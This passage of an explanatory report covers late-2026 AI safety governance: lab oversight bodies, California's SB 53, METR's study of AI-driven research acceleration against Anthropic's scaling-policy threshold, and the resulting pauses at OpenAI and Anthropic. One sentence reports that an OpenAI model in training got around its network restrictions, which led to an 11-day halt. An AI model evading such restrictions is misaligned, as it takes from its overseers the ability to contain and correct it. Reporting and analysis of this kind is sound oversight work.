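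OpenAI has an internal Safety Advisory Group and a Safety and Security Committee on its foundation's board. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the group may review decisions about whether protections are sufficient, and the committee oversees them. Enterprise DNA, a commercial site, reports that OpenAI will also bring in outside organisations to help revise the framework.

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its published framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require an outside audit of the change. The justification is useful to critics, but a developer could meet the requirement with the kind of argument in the last column of the table. Anthropic also addresses some legal requirements in separate compliance documents, so a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy does not always change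 the document that the law covers.

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to embed evaluators from several independent organisations. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the evaluators will have access to systems and data comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessment teams. They will verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research is done by AI. With that access, they could tell whether a threshold changed because staff had learned something or because a model was about to cross it, though their value will depend on what they can publish.

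For its study of Anthropic, METR had extensive access to private data, and it publicly disagreed with the company about whether Anthropic's July models might have crossed a threshold. But Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and METR could reveal only that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic removed the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. METR noted that the redactions included some of the findings that had most influenced its conclusions about risk.

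### November 2026

METR published its study on 5 November. It estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so there was roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above the doubling in Anthropic's policy. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. One of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, said Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

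Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it told them that it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, which bases the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what the company had observed in current models. According to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, that model had not met the threshold, though this was somewhat uncertain. The policy still permits the company to declare the threshold met, because it refers to progress that the company observes or expects. With a 40% chance of a real doubling, declaring the threshold met is the right choice if missing a doubling is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

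The practical effect is less clear, because the rule on outside review of Risk Reports depends on whether a model they cover has crossed this threshold. A finding about future models does not establish whether any existing model has done so. The same question affects the clauses about competitors, although the clause for a developer in the lead also covers models it is about to develop.

OpenAI described its new practices on 18 November. A model must pass a safety review before it can advance from research to internal use, and from there to customers. OpenAI also now requires safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It acknowledged that these requirements slow its releases. After a model in training got around its network restrictions in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its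 most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it also delayed the start of its next model's training from November to January. The company will use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to install computing systems that better protect its models from theft. It will also wait 14 days before it lets a newly trained model do research on future ones. METR found that Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October, so the wait would take up a sizeable part of the time between models.

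Amodei described the training delay as a proactive step, not a response to a particular danger. In *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, Nolan (2026) reports that the delay came amid growing criticism from the AI safety community and that the company's shares rose on the news. A single day's trading is weak evidence, but it does not support the view that investors always punish a company for delaying its work.

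The pause also differs from the one Anthropic used to promise, which would have stopped training until the safeguards were adequate. The new delay to training has a fixed length, which the company chose and can change. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic had told investors it might amend its policy again to preserve human control over the development of frontier models. The company did not expect to be able to let Claude safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight.
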